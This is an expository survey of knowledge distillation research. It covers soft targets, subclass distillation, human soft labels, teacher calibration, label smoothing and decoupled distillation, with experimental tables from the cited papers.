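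Soft targets matter most when images are scarce. On ImageNet with 10 images per class, a ResNet-18 reached 3.9% accuracy with true labels and 23.9% with soft targets. With 200 images per class, the figures were 37.8% and 56.8%. On TinyImageNet, Qin and colleagues estimate that training with true labels took about six times as many images to match the accuracy reached with soft targets. The teacher had trained on the whole dataset, so its outputs could pass on what it had learned from images the student never received.

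### Making room in two-class tasks

All of this depends on having several wrong answers to rank, and a two-class task has only one. For each image, ten classes give nine independent gaps between logits, and two classes give one. In *Subclass Distillation*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020) point out that the amount a student can learn about the teacher's generalisation grows in proportion to the number of classes, as long as the temperature is high or the student matches logits directly. The information in a hard label grows only logarithmically with the number of classes.

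Their remedy is to make the teacher invent finer classes. In a two-class task with five subclasses each, the teacher has ten logits and applies one softmax to all of them. Its probability for a class is the sum over that class's subclasses,

$$P(\text{class } j) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} P_{j,k}$$

and the true label constrains only this sum. Left alone, the teacher tends to put everything into one subclass, so a second loss penalises it when different images in a batch have similar logits. The student then learns to match all ten probabilities.

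Müller and colleagues tested whether the invented subclasses mean anything by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two arbitrary groups, with airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer in one. The teacher saw only the group labels. Under the best matching between its subclasses and the original classes, the two agreed on 64.6% of test images, compared with 39.3% without the second loss and 20% by chance. The researchers estimate that in the best run the subclasses added 0.94 bits per training image to the one bit in the group label.

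| Test error | True labels only | Plain distillation | Subclass distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 in two groups | 10.9% | 9.9% | 8.6% | 5.8% |
| CelebA, male or female | 2.05% | 1.83% | 1.70% | 1.51% |
| MNIST, 0–4 or 5–9 | 1.57% | 1.23% | 0.93% | 0.73% |

On CIFAR-10, the subclass student did as well as one trained on all ten true labels. On CelebA, the gain over plain distillation was about the size of the variation between runs. On a large dataset of advertising clicks, which has no known subclasses, both methods reached 71.6% accuracy. Subclasses improved the result there only when the student had a tenth of the data.

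Another MNIST experiment resembles the one with the missing 3. Müller and colleagues applied one softmax to the five low digits and another to the five high digits, which erased all information about which group was more probable. They also withheld the true labels, so the student learned only how each image's probability was divided within each group. It still classified digits as low or high with an error of 2.06%.

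This is surprising because the loss is the same whichever group has the larger logits. A likely explanation is that the gradients within each group add up to zero, so training should barely move the average of its five logits. Suppose both averages stay near zero. For a 2, the low group might have one logit of 8 and four of −2, while the high group, where nothing fits well, has logits between −1 and 1. A softmax over all ten then gives the low group more than 99% of the probability. The student would in effect choose the group in which the teacher gave one digit a much higher probability than the others.

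Subclass distillation requires retraining the teacher. Loo, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Projections of Teacher Embeddings for Few-Class Distillation*, avoided this by taking an existing teacher's last hidden layer, finding the main directions in which images of the same class differ, and dividing each class's probability along them. They merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into two, one for odd class numbers and one for even. A ResNet-56 student reached 72.9% accuracy with plain distillation, 79.9% with the invented subclasses, and 86.4% with the true 100 classes as subclasses. The teacher reached 78.7%. This split is close to ideal for the method because each half contains 50 unrelated kinds of object. On language tasks such as rating reviews, the gains over plain distillation ranged from 0.4 to 5.2 points. Dividing the classes by ordinary clustering sometimes gave worse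 results than using no subclasses.

In most of Loo and colleagues' two-class language tasks, plain distillation beat training on true labels by around a point. But the extra gain from subclasses comes from the teacher's hidden layer, so it measures similarity information in the teacher that its two output probabilities leave out.

### Soft labels from people

Soft labels can also come from people. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) asked 2,571 people to classify the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and collected 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image. The shares of people choosing each class became that image's soft label.

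Training eight kinds of image network on human soft labels instead of the usual hard ones raised their average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images. On a set of less typical images, with gazelles standing in for deer and zebras for horses, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The networks' second choices also agreed with people's about 5% more often.

Fifty judgments are too few to estimate a probability of one in a thousand, let alone one in a million. Any benefit must therefore come from wrong answers that people give fairly often. Most of the disagreement was in about 30% of the images, and the soft labels for the rest were nearly the same as hard labels.

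Peterson and colleagues also separated similarity between classes from similarity between images. They replaced each image's label with the average for its class, leaving ten soft labels, and used these to fine-tune networks already trained on CIFAR-10. For the VGG network, cross-entropy with people's answers on held-out images was 0.54 after fine-tuning on hard labels, 0.42 with class averages and 0.34 with individual soft labels. People's answers about a particular image therefore contain information that the class average lacks. But this advantage nearly disappeared when cross-entropy was measured against the true labels of newly collected images. VGG scored 0.51 with class averages and 0.49 with individual labels, and another network did slightly better with the averages.

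In a last comparison, Peterson and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on hard labels only, drawing a new label from the distribution of human answers each time an image came up. VGG's cross-entropy with people's answers was then 0.35, almost the same as after training on the full distributions. Fine-tuning lasted 150 epochs, so the network could train on up to 150 draws for the same image.

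## What the probabilities say about confidence

In the last experiment by Peterson and colleagues, an image's label could change each time the network saw it. Most datasets instead give each image one label that stays the same throughout training. If people would call a blurry photograph a cat 70% of the time and a dog 30% of the time, it is still labeled either "cat" or "dog", and the label doesn't show that the photograph was ambiguous.

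*A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) explains soft targets by treating each label as a random draw from the true class probabilities for that input, called the Bayes class probabilities. A good teacher's soft target estimates these probabilities, so a student can learn from it how confident to be. This benefit exists even with two classes, where there is only one wrong answer and so no ranking of wrong answers to learn.

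### One label is one draw

Suppose the true probabilities for the photograph are 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, and a student predicts exactly that. Its loss is 0.357 if the label is "cat" and 1.204 if the label is "dog". The expected loss is 0.611, but each label gives a value well above or below it, with a variance of

$$0.7 \times 0.3 \times (1.204 - 0.357)^2 \approx 0.151$$

Over 100 photographs like this one, the average loss has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.151/100}$, or about 0.039. If the targets are the true probabilities instead, the loss is 0.611 on every photograph, with no label noise.

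An error of 0.039 is large enough to make the worse of two students look better. Suppose a second, overconfident student predicts 0.8 and 0.2. Its expected loss is 0.639, which is 0.028 higher than the first student's. But there is about an 11% chance that at least 76 of the 100 labels are "cat", in which case the overconfident student gets the lower loss. With the true probabilities as targets, the first student always has the lower loss.

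Menon and colleagues state this generally. Let $f$ be a student, $\ell$ the loss, $p^*$ the true probabilities and $(x_n, y_n)$ the $N$ training examples. The average losses with hard labels and with the true probabilities are

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \ell(y_n, f(x_n)), \qquad \hat R_*(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{y} p^*(y \mid x_n)\,\ell(y, f(x_n))$$

Both have the same expected value, namely the student's expected loss on new data. Their Lemma 1 states that for any fixed student,

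$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat R_*(f)] \le \mathrm{Var}[\hat R(f)]$$

The two variances differ by the average label noise divided by $N$. Soft targets can't remove the variance that comes from some inputs being harder than others. The two variances are equal only if, for every input, the student has the same loss on every label that could occur. This happens when each input has only one possible label, or when the student always predicts 0.5 for each of two labels, so its loss is 0.693 either way.

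One experiment tested this idea on points drawn from two overlapping clouds in ten dimensions, for which the true probabilities could be computed. With small samples, a linear student was noticeably more accurate when trained on these probabilities than on labels. The advantage shrank as the sample grew, as expected if it comes from label noise, which averages out over many examples.

Collecting several labels per input is a partial remedy. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, show that averaging $k$ of a teacher's answers reduces the noise variance by a factor of $k$. Ten labels per photograph would cut the variance from 0.151 to 0.015. They also trained students on a dataset of house prices, using 1,000 students at each of several levels of teacher noise. The variance between students grew in proportion to the noise for linear regression, and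 more than proportionally for neural networks.

### Learning speech from 3% of the data

In 2015, Hinton and colleagues expected a student to need much less data with soft targets, partly because soft targets make the gradients vary less. They tested this on their speech model, which has 85 million parameters and classifies short frames of audio.

| Training data | Targets | Accuracy on training frames | Accuracy on test frames |
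|---|---|---|---|
| All (about 700 million frames) | Hard labels | 63.4% | 58.9% |
| 3% (about 20 million frames) | Hard labels | 67.3% | 44.5% |
| 3% (about 20 million frames) | Soft targets | 65.4% | 57.0% |

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports that when a model was trained on 3% of the data with hard labels, its test accuracy peaked at 44.5% and then fell sharply, so training had to be stopped early. With soft targets and the same 3%, the model settled at 57.0% without early stopping, recovering 12.5 of the 14.4 points lost by using less data.

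Label noise probably explains part of this. Even with all the data, the model got only 58.9% of test frames right, so many frames must be ambiguous, and a network this large can memorise an arbitrary label for each one. But the teacher had trained on the full dataset, as in the tests by Qin and colleagues, and so had learned from the 97% that the student never received. A teacher trained on the same 3% would presumably have been much worse. The result shows how efficiently soft targets pass on what a well-trained model has learned, but not how much of the benefit came from removing noise, from the similarity information in the wrong answers, or from whatever regularisation any softened target provides.

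### Why a more accurate teacher can teach worse

A real teacher has only an estimate $p_t$ of the true probabilities. Write $\tilde R(f)$ for the average loss on the teacher's soft targets and $R(f)$ for the expected loss on new data. Menon and colleagues prove a bound of the form

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R(f) - R(f))^2\big] \le \frac{1}{N}\mathrm{Var}\Big[\sum_y p_t(y \mid x)\,\ell(y, f(x))\Big] + C\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p_t(x) - p^*(x)\rVert^2$$

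where $C$ is a constant. The first term shrinks as the transfer set grows. The second depends on the teacher's squared error and doesn't shrink.

Suppose the true probabilities for the photograph are 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, but a teacher gives 0.9 and 0.1. The teacher's squared error is $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$. A student that copies the teacher's probabilities has an expected cross-entropy loss of 0.765 instead of 0.611, and more photographs labelled this way won't reduce it. Hard labels are noisier, but 70% of them are "cat" in the long run, so a student trained on enough of them can learn the true probabilities. This fits a finding in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that distillation cannot reach a lower loss than ordinary training when both have enough data or compute.

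The overconfident teacher's top answer is still "cat", so it is just as accurate as a teacher with perfect probabilities. Menon and colleagues made a family of such teachers for their synthetic data by distorting the true probabilities without changing which class was more probable. The teachers were all equally accurate, but their students' accuracy varied. The best student came from the undistorted teacher, and student accuracy closely followed the teacher's squared error.

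They found a similar pattern with real teachers on CIFAR-100, using ResNets with 8 to 56 layers to teach an 8-layer ResNet. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their cross-entropy on test labels and their calibration got worse. Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. The 14-layer teacher had the best probabilities and produced the best student. The trend was broadly the same for students with 14 and 20 layers.

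The theory has acknowledged limits. It gives only an upper bound, which may be loose, so a teacher with a large squared error could still be a good one. It also assumes that the teacher and student train on separate samples, but many distillation experiments reuse the teacher's training data, on which the teacher is likely to be overconfident. Outside synthetic problems, nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers have to judge a teacher's probabilities by how well they fit held-out labels.

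In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of student on CIFAR-100 with 17 teachers. For the two kinds of student, the teacher's calibration error explained 92% and 90% of the variance in student accuracy, while the teacher's accuracy explained 68% and 56%. Teachers differ in many ways, so this correlation alone doesn't show that calibration is the cause.

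Their second experiment is more informative because it changes a teacher's confidence without changing its accuracy. They divided the teacher's logits, but not the student's, by an extra 1.5. This improved the student in ten of eleven teacher-student pairings on CIFAR-100, by 0.1 to 2.2 points. On ImageNet, a small MobileNet reached 68.9% without a teacher, 68.6% with an ordinary ResNet-50 teacher and 71.6% with the softened teacher.

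However, the softened teachers were not always better calibrated. In one pairing, the extra softening made the teacher underconfident, which raised its calibration error from 0.081 to 0.131 on the all-class measure used for the correlation. The student still improved by about a point. Kim, Park and colleagues suggest that an underconfident teacher compensates for the true labels in the loss, which always put 100% on one class. If so, the best teacher for a mixed loss is somewhat softer than the true probabilities.

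Overconfidence may also explain why large teachers often produce worse students than expected. Yang and Song (2021), in *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration*, found that larger teachers produced better students once the teachers were calibrated. But overconfidence can't be the only reason. The language-model teachers in *Distillation Scaling Laws* had calibration errors of only 0.4% to 0.6% at every size, yet beyond some point a stronger teacher still made a small student worse. The KL divergence between teacher and student rose steadily as the teachers improved, so the students were increasingly unable to match them. The bound above doesn't account for this limit on what a student can learn.

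In *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation via Cross-Entropy*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) used ImageNet to simulate an extreme case, a teacher that is always right and always certain. Their student, a ResNet-50, reached 76.55% accuracy without a teacher.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Change in student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 71.86% | +0.43 points |
| ResNet-34 | 73.62% | +0.34 points |
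| ResNet-50 | 76.55% | +0.33 points |
| ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing | 76.64% | +0.54 points |
| "Perfect" teacher | 100% | −0.10 points |

Label smoothing gives every wrong class the same small probability, which makes the trained teacher less confident. In this experiment the student received only the teacher's probability for the correct class, which weighted an extra copy of the ordinary loss. Images therefore counted for less when the teacher gave the correct class a low probability. The perfect teacher gave every image a weight of 1, which doubled the ordinary loss, so it could hardly have helped. The differences among the first three teachers are small enough to be chance, but the gains of 0.3 to 0.5 points suggest that a teacher's confidence in the correct class helps the student somewhat, even without information about the wrong classes.

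### When a student inherits overconfidence

A student that matched its teacher's probabilities exactly on new inputs would have the same calibration, but real students match them only roughly. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) points out that the usual distillation loss transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration. A student can learn to be as confident as its teacher without learning to be right as often, which makes it overconfident even if the teacher was not.

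When the teacher is overconfident, the student usually is too. In one pairing that Kim, Park and colleagues tested, the overconfident part of the calibration error was 11.2% for the teacher and 11.1% for the student. Softening the teacher reduced these to 2.4% and 2.9%. In another pairing, the student was more overconfident than its teacher, at 16.9% compared with 9.3%.

*Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model on multiple-choice algebra problems. The teacher's average confidence was 74.5%, but its accuracy was only 44.7%. Its student had 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. The researchers then trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the teacher's hidden layers and used the probe's probabilities as soft targets instead. The probe had 52% confidence and 50.3% accuracy, and its student had 35.5% confidence and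 29.4% accuracy. So the teacher's hidden layers contained a better estimate of its uncertainty than its output did. Both students did poorly, though, since guessing among five options gives 20% accuracy.

Changing the inputs can also improve the student's calibration. In the blended-image experiments in *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, students of well-calibrated teachers were well calibrated, and the student of an overconfident ResNet was better calibrated than its teacher without losing accuracy.

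Hard labels can make a student overconfident even when the teacher is not. If a teacher correctly gives 0.7 to cat and 0.3 to dog, its top answer is "cat" every time. A student trained on top answers moves closer to 100% confidence in "cat" as training continues, but is right only 70% of the time. *Distillation Scaling Laws* confirms this with students of 198 million parameters. Those trained on full distributions were well calibrated against real text, and their calibration improved when the training data grew from about 4 billion tokens to 128 billion. Those trained on top answers were overconfident, and more data made their calibration worse. They were well calibrated only as predictors of the teacher's top answer, which they had been trained to predict.

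Sampled answers don't have this bias on average, but training on only one sample per prompt can still cause problems. Cui and Pei found that students trained this way varied too little in their own answers and too much from one student to another. A likely reason is that each student learns to repeat the one sampled answer it was trained on for each prompt, so students trained on different samples learn different answers.

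A student can also become overconfident when its teacher has information the student lacks. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model as the student but has extra material in its prompt, such as a worked solution. The model writes an answer followed by a confidence score. If the student solves a problem 70% of the time, its score should be 0.7. With the solution in its prompt, the teacher gives a score close to 1, and the student learns to do the same.

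There is a proof that no rule based on the problem alone can reproduce the teacher's chance of success when the teacher's extra material is informative. The rule with the lowest squared error predicts the student's own success rate. People usually choose extra material that helps, so the teacher's confidence is on average too high a target for the student.

Their measurements support part of this. On science questions, one version of the method raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, from 89.7% to 97.2%. But accuracy rose more, from 31.0% to 49.1%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 58.7 to 48.1 points. The gap also fell, sometimes only slightly, in the other seven combinations of model, task and method. The distilled models were still badly overconfident, but less so than before distillation.

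Zhang and colleagues propose keeping the reasoning targets unchanged and replacing the confidence score with the student's measured success rate over several attempts. With this change, the student went from 48.1 points overconfident to 11.8 points underconfident. The method worked less well for Olmo-3-7B, a model of similar size, which was still overconfident by 8 to 23 points.

There is much less evidence for agents, which take many steps and can reach situations that their teacher would have avoided. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, describes the transfer of calibration to smaller student agents as largely untested.

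### Why a small network may be enough

When the teacher is moderately confident, the student can also be a smaller network. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the correct logit grows, so training keeps moving the weights further from their initial values. With a soft target of 0.7, the student only has to reach a logit gap of 0.85, and a larger gap raises the loss.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* turns this into a result about network size. Its student has one hidden layer and two classes to separate, and its teacher is an idealised network of infinite width. Let $\gamma$ be the margin, a measure of how cleanly the random features of such a network separate the classes, and $\epsilon$ the classification error to reach on the training data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of neurons that suffices is

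$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2\epsilon} \text{ with soft targets}, \qquad \frac{1}{\gamma^4} \text{ with hard labels}$$

If $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$ are both 0.01, these are one million and 100 million. The advantage is greatest when the classes are hard to separate. The proposed explanation is that a randomly initialised network already has useful features. Soft targets let the student learn to weight these features while staying close to its initial weights, whereas hard labels move it further from them and can damage the features.

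Both formulas are upper bounds, so they don't prove that a network trained on hard labels needs that many neurons. The assumptions keep every teacher probability between 0.38 and 0.62, so the teacher is much less confident than most real teachers.

The experiments show the predicted pattern. A teacher with 512 hidden neurons and much smaller students were trained to decide whether an MNIST digit was above 4. A student with four hidden neurons reached 88.8% accuracy with hard labels and 95.6% with soft targets. Without the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, which are easy to confuse, the figures were 93.0% and 95.8%. A student with eight hidden neurons, using all the digits, reached 95.8% with hard labels and 96.6% with soft targets. Even with two classes, the teacher's confidence can reflect similarity between digits, because a 4 that looks like a 9 should get a less confident answer than a clear 0.

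## Experiments that separate similarity from mere softness

A soft target of 0.7 for the correct class keeps a student's logits small, but so does any target that gives the wrong classes some probability, even one made without a teacher. A possible rival explanation of distillation is that soft targets help mainly by stopping the student from becoming overconfident, and that the similarities between classes add little.

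Label smoothing is the usual way to soften a target without a teacher. With $K$ classes and a smoothing factor $\alpha$, the target for class $i$ is

$$y_i^{\text{smooth}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_i + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the true label and 0 otherwise. With 100 classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the correct class gets 0.901 and each of the others 0.001. The loss is lowest when the correct logit is $\ln 901$, or about 6.8, above every other logit.

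### The case for mere softness

Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, point out that the loss on a smoothed label splits into two parts:

$$H(y^{\text{smooth}}, q) = (1-\alpha)\,H(y,q) + \alpha\,H(u,q)$$

Here $q$ is the student's distribution and $u$ gives every class the same probability. This is the usual distillation loss with $u$ in place of the teacher's distribution, so label smoothing is distillation from a "teacher" that outputs $u$ for every image.

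They then tested how good a real teacher has to be. One teacher, a ResNet-18 trained for a single epoch, classified only 15% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly. They also designed a target by hand, giving the correct class a probability of 0.99 and splitting the remaining 0.01 equally among the others, then softened it at a temperature of 20 or more. At $T = 20$, the correct class gets 0.0157 and each wrong class gets 0.0099.

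| Training target, in addition to the true label | MobileNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 70.3% |
| Label smoothing | 69.3% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-18 trained for one epoch | 70.7% | 71.8% |
| Hand-designed target | 70.9% | 72.1% |
| Fully trained ResNet-18 | 71.1% | 72.1% |

Even a teacher weaker than its student could help. A ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 77.3% when its teacher was a MobileNetV2 with only 68.4% accuracy. Yuan and colleagues concluded that regularisation is at least as important as similarity information.

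The weak teachers are not very good evidence that a student can gain a lot without similarity information. Guessing among 100 classes would give 1% accuracy, so the one-epoch network, at 15%, may already have learned which classes resemble each other. The hand-designed target is better evidence because it doesn't rank the wrong answers at all, and the student still gains a lot from it. A real teacher might produce the same gain in a different way, though.

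In the table, the hand-designed target produced about three times the gain of label smoothing, although both depend only on the true label. Softening at a high temperature seems to regularise these networks better than ordinary label smoothing does. So a real teacher could beat label smoothing for reasons other than the similarity information in its targets. A fair test of the rival view needs a control that uses the same temperature as the real teacher and is about as soft.

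On larger datasets, real teachers did slightly better than the hand-designed target. On TinyImageNet, they were ahead by 0.1 to 0.3 points for all four students. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 gained 0.56 points from a real teacher, 0.40 from the hand-designed target and 0.18 from label smoothing.

### Shuffling the wrong answers

A more direct test keeps the teacher's probabilities but assigns them to the wrong classes. *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) ran this test on students with the same architecture as their teachers. The students trained on CIFAR-100 at $T = 1$, without true labels in the main experiment. They still made fewer errors than their teachers, so distillation can help even when the student isn't a smaller model.

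One control keeps the teacher's highest probability in place and randomly shuffles the others. This preserves how confident the teacher is about each image and how unevenly it spreads the remaining probability, but destroys the information about which classes are similar. Another control trains the student on true labels and uses the teacher's highest probability only to weight each image, so that images count more when the teacher is confident.

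| DenseNet size (parameters) | Teacher's error | Full soft targets | Wrong answers shuffled | Weighted true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.84% | 17.84% |
| 16 million | 17.69% | 16.69% | 17.43% | 17.42% |
| 22 million | 17.16% | 16.36% | 16.84% | 17.16% |
| 50 million | 16.87% | 16.00% | 16.34% | 17.12% |

On average, full soft targets reduced the error by 0.99 points, shuffled targets by 0.38 and weights by 0.11. Shuffling therefore removed about 60% of the benefit, which is hard to explain if softness is all that matters. The remaining 40% can't come from similarity. The figures are somewhat noisy, but full soft targets did best for all four networks.

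The weights helped only two of the four networks. This was a weak test, though, because the teachers had learned to classify almost every CIFAR training image correctly. Their highest probability was presumably close to 1 for most images, which would have made the weights nearly equal.

### Smoothing, weighting and class similarity

Tang, Shivanna and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation*, worked out more exactly how a soft target acts as a weight. Let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the teacher's and student's probabilities for the correct class. At $T = 1$, the gradient on the correct logit is $q_t - p_t$ with the soft target and $q_t - 1$ with the true label, so the soft target multiplies the usual gradient by

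$$\frac{p_t - q_t}{1 - q_t}$$

Suppose the student gives the correct class a probability of 0.5. The factor is 0.8 if the teacher gives that class 0.9, but only 0.2 if the teacher gives it 0.6. The student therefore learns more from images that the teacher classifies correctly with high confidence. In a two-class task, the gradient on the other logit is equal and opposite to the gradient on the correct one, so this factor describes the teacher's whole effect.

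With more classes, the teacher can also convey similarity between them. To separate the effects, Tang and colleagues built several artificial targets. One kept the teacher's probability for the correct class and divided the rest equally among the other classes. Another contained only the similarity between classes, calculated from the weights in the teacher's last layer, so it was the same for every image of a class. A third averaged these two targets.

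| Target | CIFAR-100 (ResNet-20) | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 72.5% | 76.3% |
| Label smoothing | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| Class similarity only | 74.3% | 77.0% |
| Teacher's confidence, rest divided equally | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Average of the two artificial targets | 75.2% | 77.2% |
| Full soft targets | 75.9% | 77.5% |

Label smoothing alone produced about 40% of the gain from full soft targets on both datasets. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) reports a similar share on ImageNet, where soft labels without a teacher raised a ResNet-18's accuracy by 0.45 points, compared with 1.06 points for a real teacher. However, the teacher-free labels passed on much less of the teacher's insensitivity to colour.

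Some of the 1.2-point gain on CIFAR-100 from replacing label smoothing with the teacher's confidence may come from a better form of smoothing rather than from information about which images are hard. Tang and colleagues softened the confidence targets at temperatures of 5 and 25, and the results from Yuan and colleagues suggest that high temperatures can help even when the target contains no such information.

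The comparison between the confidence target and the full soft target is better matched, because both contain the teacher's probability for the correct class and differ in how they distribute the rest. The full soft target scored 0.9 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 points higher on ImageNet. In the shuffling experiment, the corresponding difference averaged 0.6 points. These results are fairly consistent given how different the networks were. Based on them, knowing which wrong answers are likely adds between half a point and one point.

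Some of this value seems to come from individual images. The averaged target contains the teacher's confidence and the similarity between classes, but it doesn't include details such as one particular 2 looking like a 7. It was 0.7 points behind on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 behind on ImageNet. But averaging also dilutes the confidence and similarity information, which could explain part of the difference.

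Tang and colleagues also varied the similarity between classes, using artificial data with 50 classes in ten groups. When the classes were unrelated, the confidence target did slightly better than the full soft targets (57.1% compared with 56.0%). When classes within a group were fairly similar, the full soft targets did better (57.7% compared with 56.3%). We would expect this pattern if the ranking of the wrong answers helps by conveying similarity.

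### Training on only the wrong answers

Another approach is to split the loss itself. Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation*, show that the KL divergence between teacher and student is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathrm{KL}(b^p\,\|\,b^q) + (1-p_t)\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,\hat q)$$

The pair $b$ contains only the probability of the correct class and the total probability of the wrong classes. The distribution $\hat p$ contains the probabilities of the individual wrong classes, rescaled to add up to 1.

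For the BMW photograph, Student A and Student B both gave the correct class a probability of 0.70, so the part for the correct class is 0.204 for both. The part for the wrong classes is 0.004 for Student A, which gave more probability to the garbage truck, and 3.25 for Student B, which gave more to the carrot. But the teacher gave the BMW a probability of 0.952, so the formula multiplies the wrong-class parts by only 0.048, which leaves 0.0002 and 0.157. The teacher's ranking of the wrong classes therefore counts less when the teacher is more confident.

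Zhao and colleagues trained students on each part separately, along with the true labels. In the runs with only the wrong-class part, they dropped the factor $1-p_t$.

| Teacher and student (CIFAR-100) | True labels only | Ordinary distillation | Correct-class part only | Wrong-class part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32×4, ResNet8×4 | 72.5% | 73.6% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
| ResNet32×4, ShuffleNet-V1 | 70.5% | 74.3% | 70.5% | 74.9% |
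| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 | 73.3% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 74.8% |
| WRN-40-2, ShuffleNet-V1 | 70.5% | 74.9% | 70.6% | 75.1% |

The two parts are not clean measures of similarity and softness, so these results don't establish that the benefit comes entirely from the wrong answers. The correct-class part hurt accuracy mostly because the temperature was 4. For the WRN pair, accuracy was 73.2% at $T = 1$, about the same as with true labels alone, and fell steadily as the temperature rose. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that a high temperature pushes the wrong logits up, but this part of the loss doesn't determine which ones should rise.

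The wrong-class part also contains softness. It stops the student from giving nearly all of the remaining probability to one wrong class. A uniform target for the wrong classes would do that too, but the experiment included neither this control nor a shuffled one. The correct-class part was useless here, while the confidence target of Tang and colleagues worked well, probably because their target also trained the student to give the wrong classes equal probability.

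For the ResNet pair in the same paper, dropping the factor $1-p_t$ while keeping both parts raised accuracy from 73.6% to 74.8%, and giving the wrong-class part a weight of 8 raised it to 76.3%. Removing the correct-class part at that weight lowered it to 75.3%. So the ordinary loss seems to make poor use of the wrong answers, and the correct-class part adds about one percentage point once the wrong-class part has enough weight. This also weakens the evidence from the tie between real teachers and the hand-designed target of Yuan and colleagues, since their experiments with real teachers used the ordinary loss.

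The correct-class part was more useful when the training data were harder. It added 0.6 points when 30% of the training labels were wrong, but nothing when 10% were wrong. *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* reports a similar pattern with photographs of cats and dogs, where there is only one wrong answer. Soft labels helped more after the researchers added noise to the photographs.

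Zhou, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation*, also removed the teacher's influence on the correct logit, using the same WRN pair and temperature. Their student reached only 73.5%, compared with 74.9% for ordinary distillation. Their result was probably different because they did not rescale the wrong-class probabilities. Their loss could still push all the wrong logits up together, whereas in the rescaled version only the differences between those logits matter.

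### Teachers trained with label smoothing

In 2019, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton found in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that training a network on smoothed labels can make it a worse teacher, which should not happen if softness were all that mattered. They first repeated the MNIST experiment from the 2015 distillation paper, with a teacher that made 67 test errors and a student that made 74. When they trained the teacher with label smoothing instead of dropout (another regulariser), its errors fell to 59, but its student's rose to 91.

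Their explanation concerns the teacher's logits for the incorrect classes. Of the two 2s from earlier, one looks like a 3 and the other like a 7. When a teacher trains on hard labels, the loss barely constrains the small probabilities, so they can differ considerably between the two images. With smoothed labels and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target for both images is 0.91 for 2 and 0.01 for every other digit. Any difference between the probabilities for 3 and 7 now increases the loss, so training removes it.

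The same thing happens in the teacher's last hidden layer. If $h$ is the list of activations for an image and $w_k$ the weights for class $k$, then

$$\lVert h - w_k \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 - 2\,h\cdot w_k + \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every class and the last is usually about the same, so a higher logit $h \cdot w_k$ means the image is closer to the weights for that class. If the logits for the wrong classes are equal, an image of a 2 is about equally far from the weights for every other digit. Müller and colleagues plotted these activations for several image networks and found that training images of the same class formed broad clusters after training on hard labels, but tight ones after label smoothing. The tight clusters were more spread out for new images, so a teacher trained with label smoothing might convey more on a new transfer set than on its own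 training data.

Another experiment compared softness with similarity on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-56 as the teacher and an older network, AlexNet, as the student. Softness was measured as the average probability on the wrong classes, so that equally soft targets could be compared. Training the student with label smoothing slightly lowered its accuracy. Distillation from a teacher trained on hard labels beat label smoothing at every temperature tested. Distillation from teachers trained with label smoothing was no better than applying label smoothing to the student directly, and sometimes worse. Softness alone therefore can't explain the benefit of distillation for this pair of networks.

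Later studies disagree about how general this is. On CIFAR-100, Tang and colleagues found that label smoothing raised a teacher's accuracy from 75.4% to 76.7% but lowered its student's from 76.0% to 75.0%. Students that received only the teacher's confidence also lost 0.7 points of accuracy, so smoothing seems to erase information about which images are hard as well as about similarity.

On ImageNet, however, *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reports that a ResNet-18 reached 71.8% accuracy with a smoothed ResNet-50 teacher and 71.5% with an unsmoothed one. Yang and colleagues also got a better student from a smoothed teacher, but they passed on only the probability of the correct class, so smoothing could not have harmed the student by erasing the differences between wrong classes.

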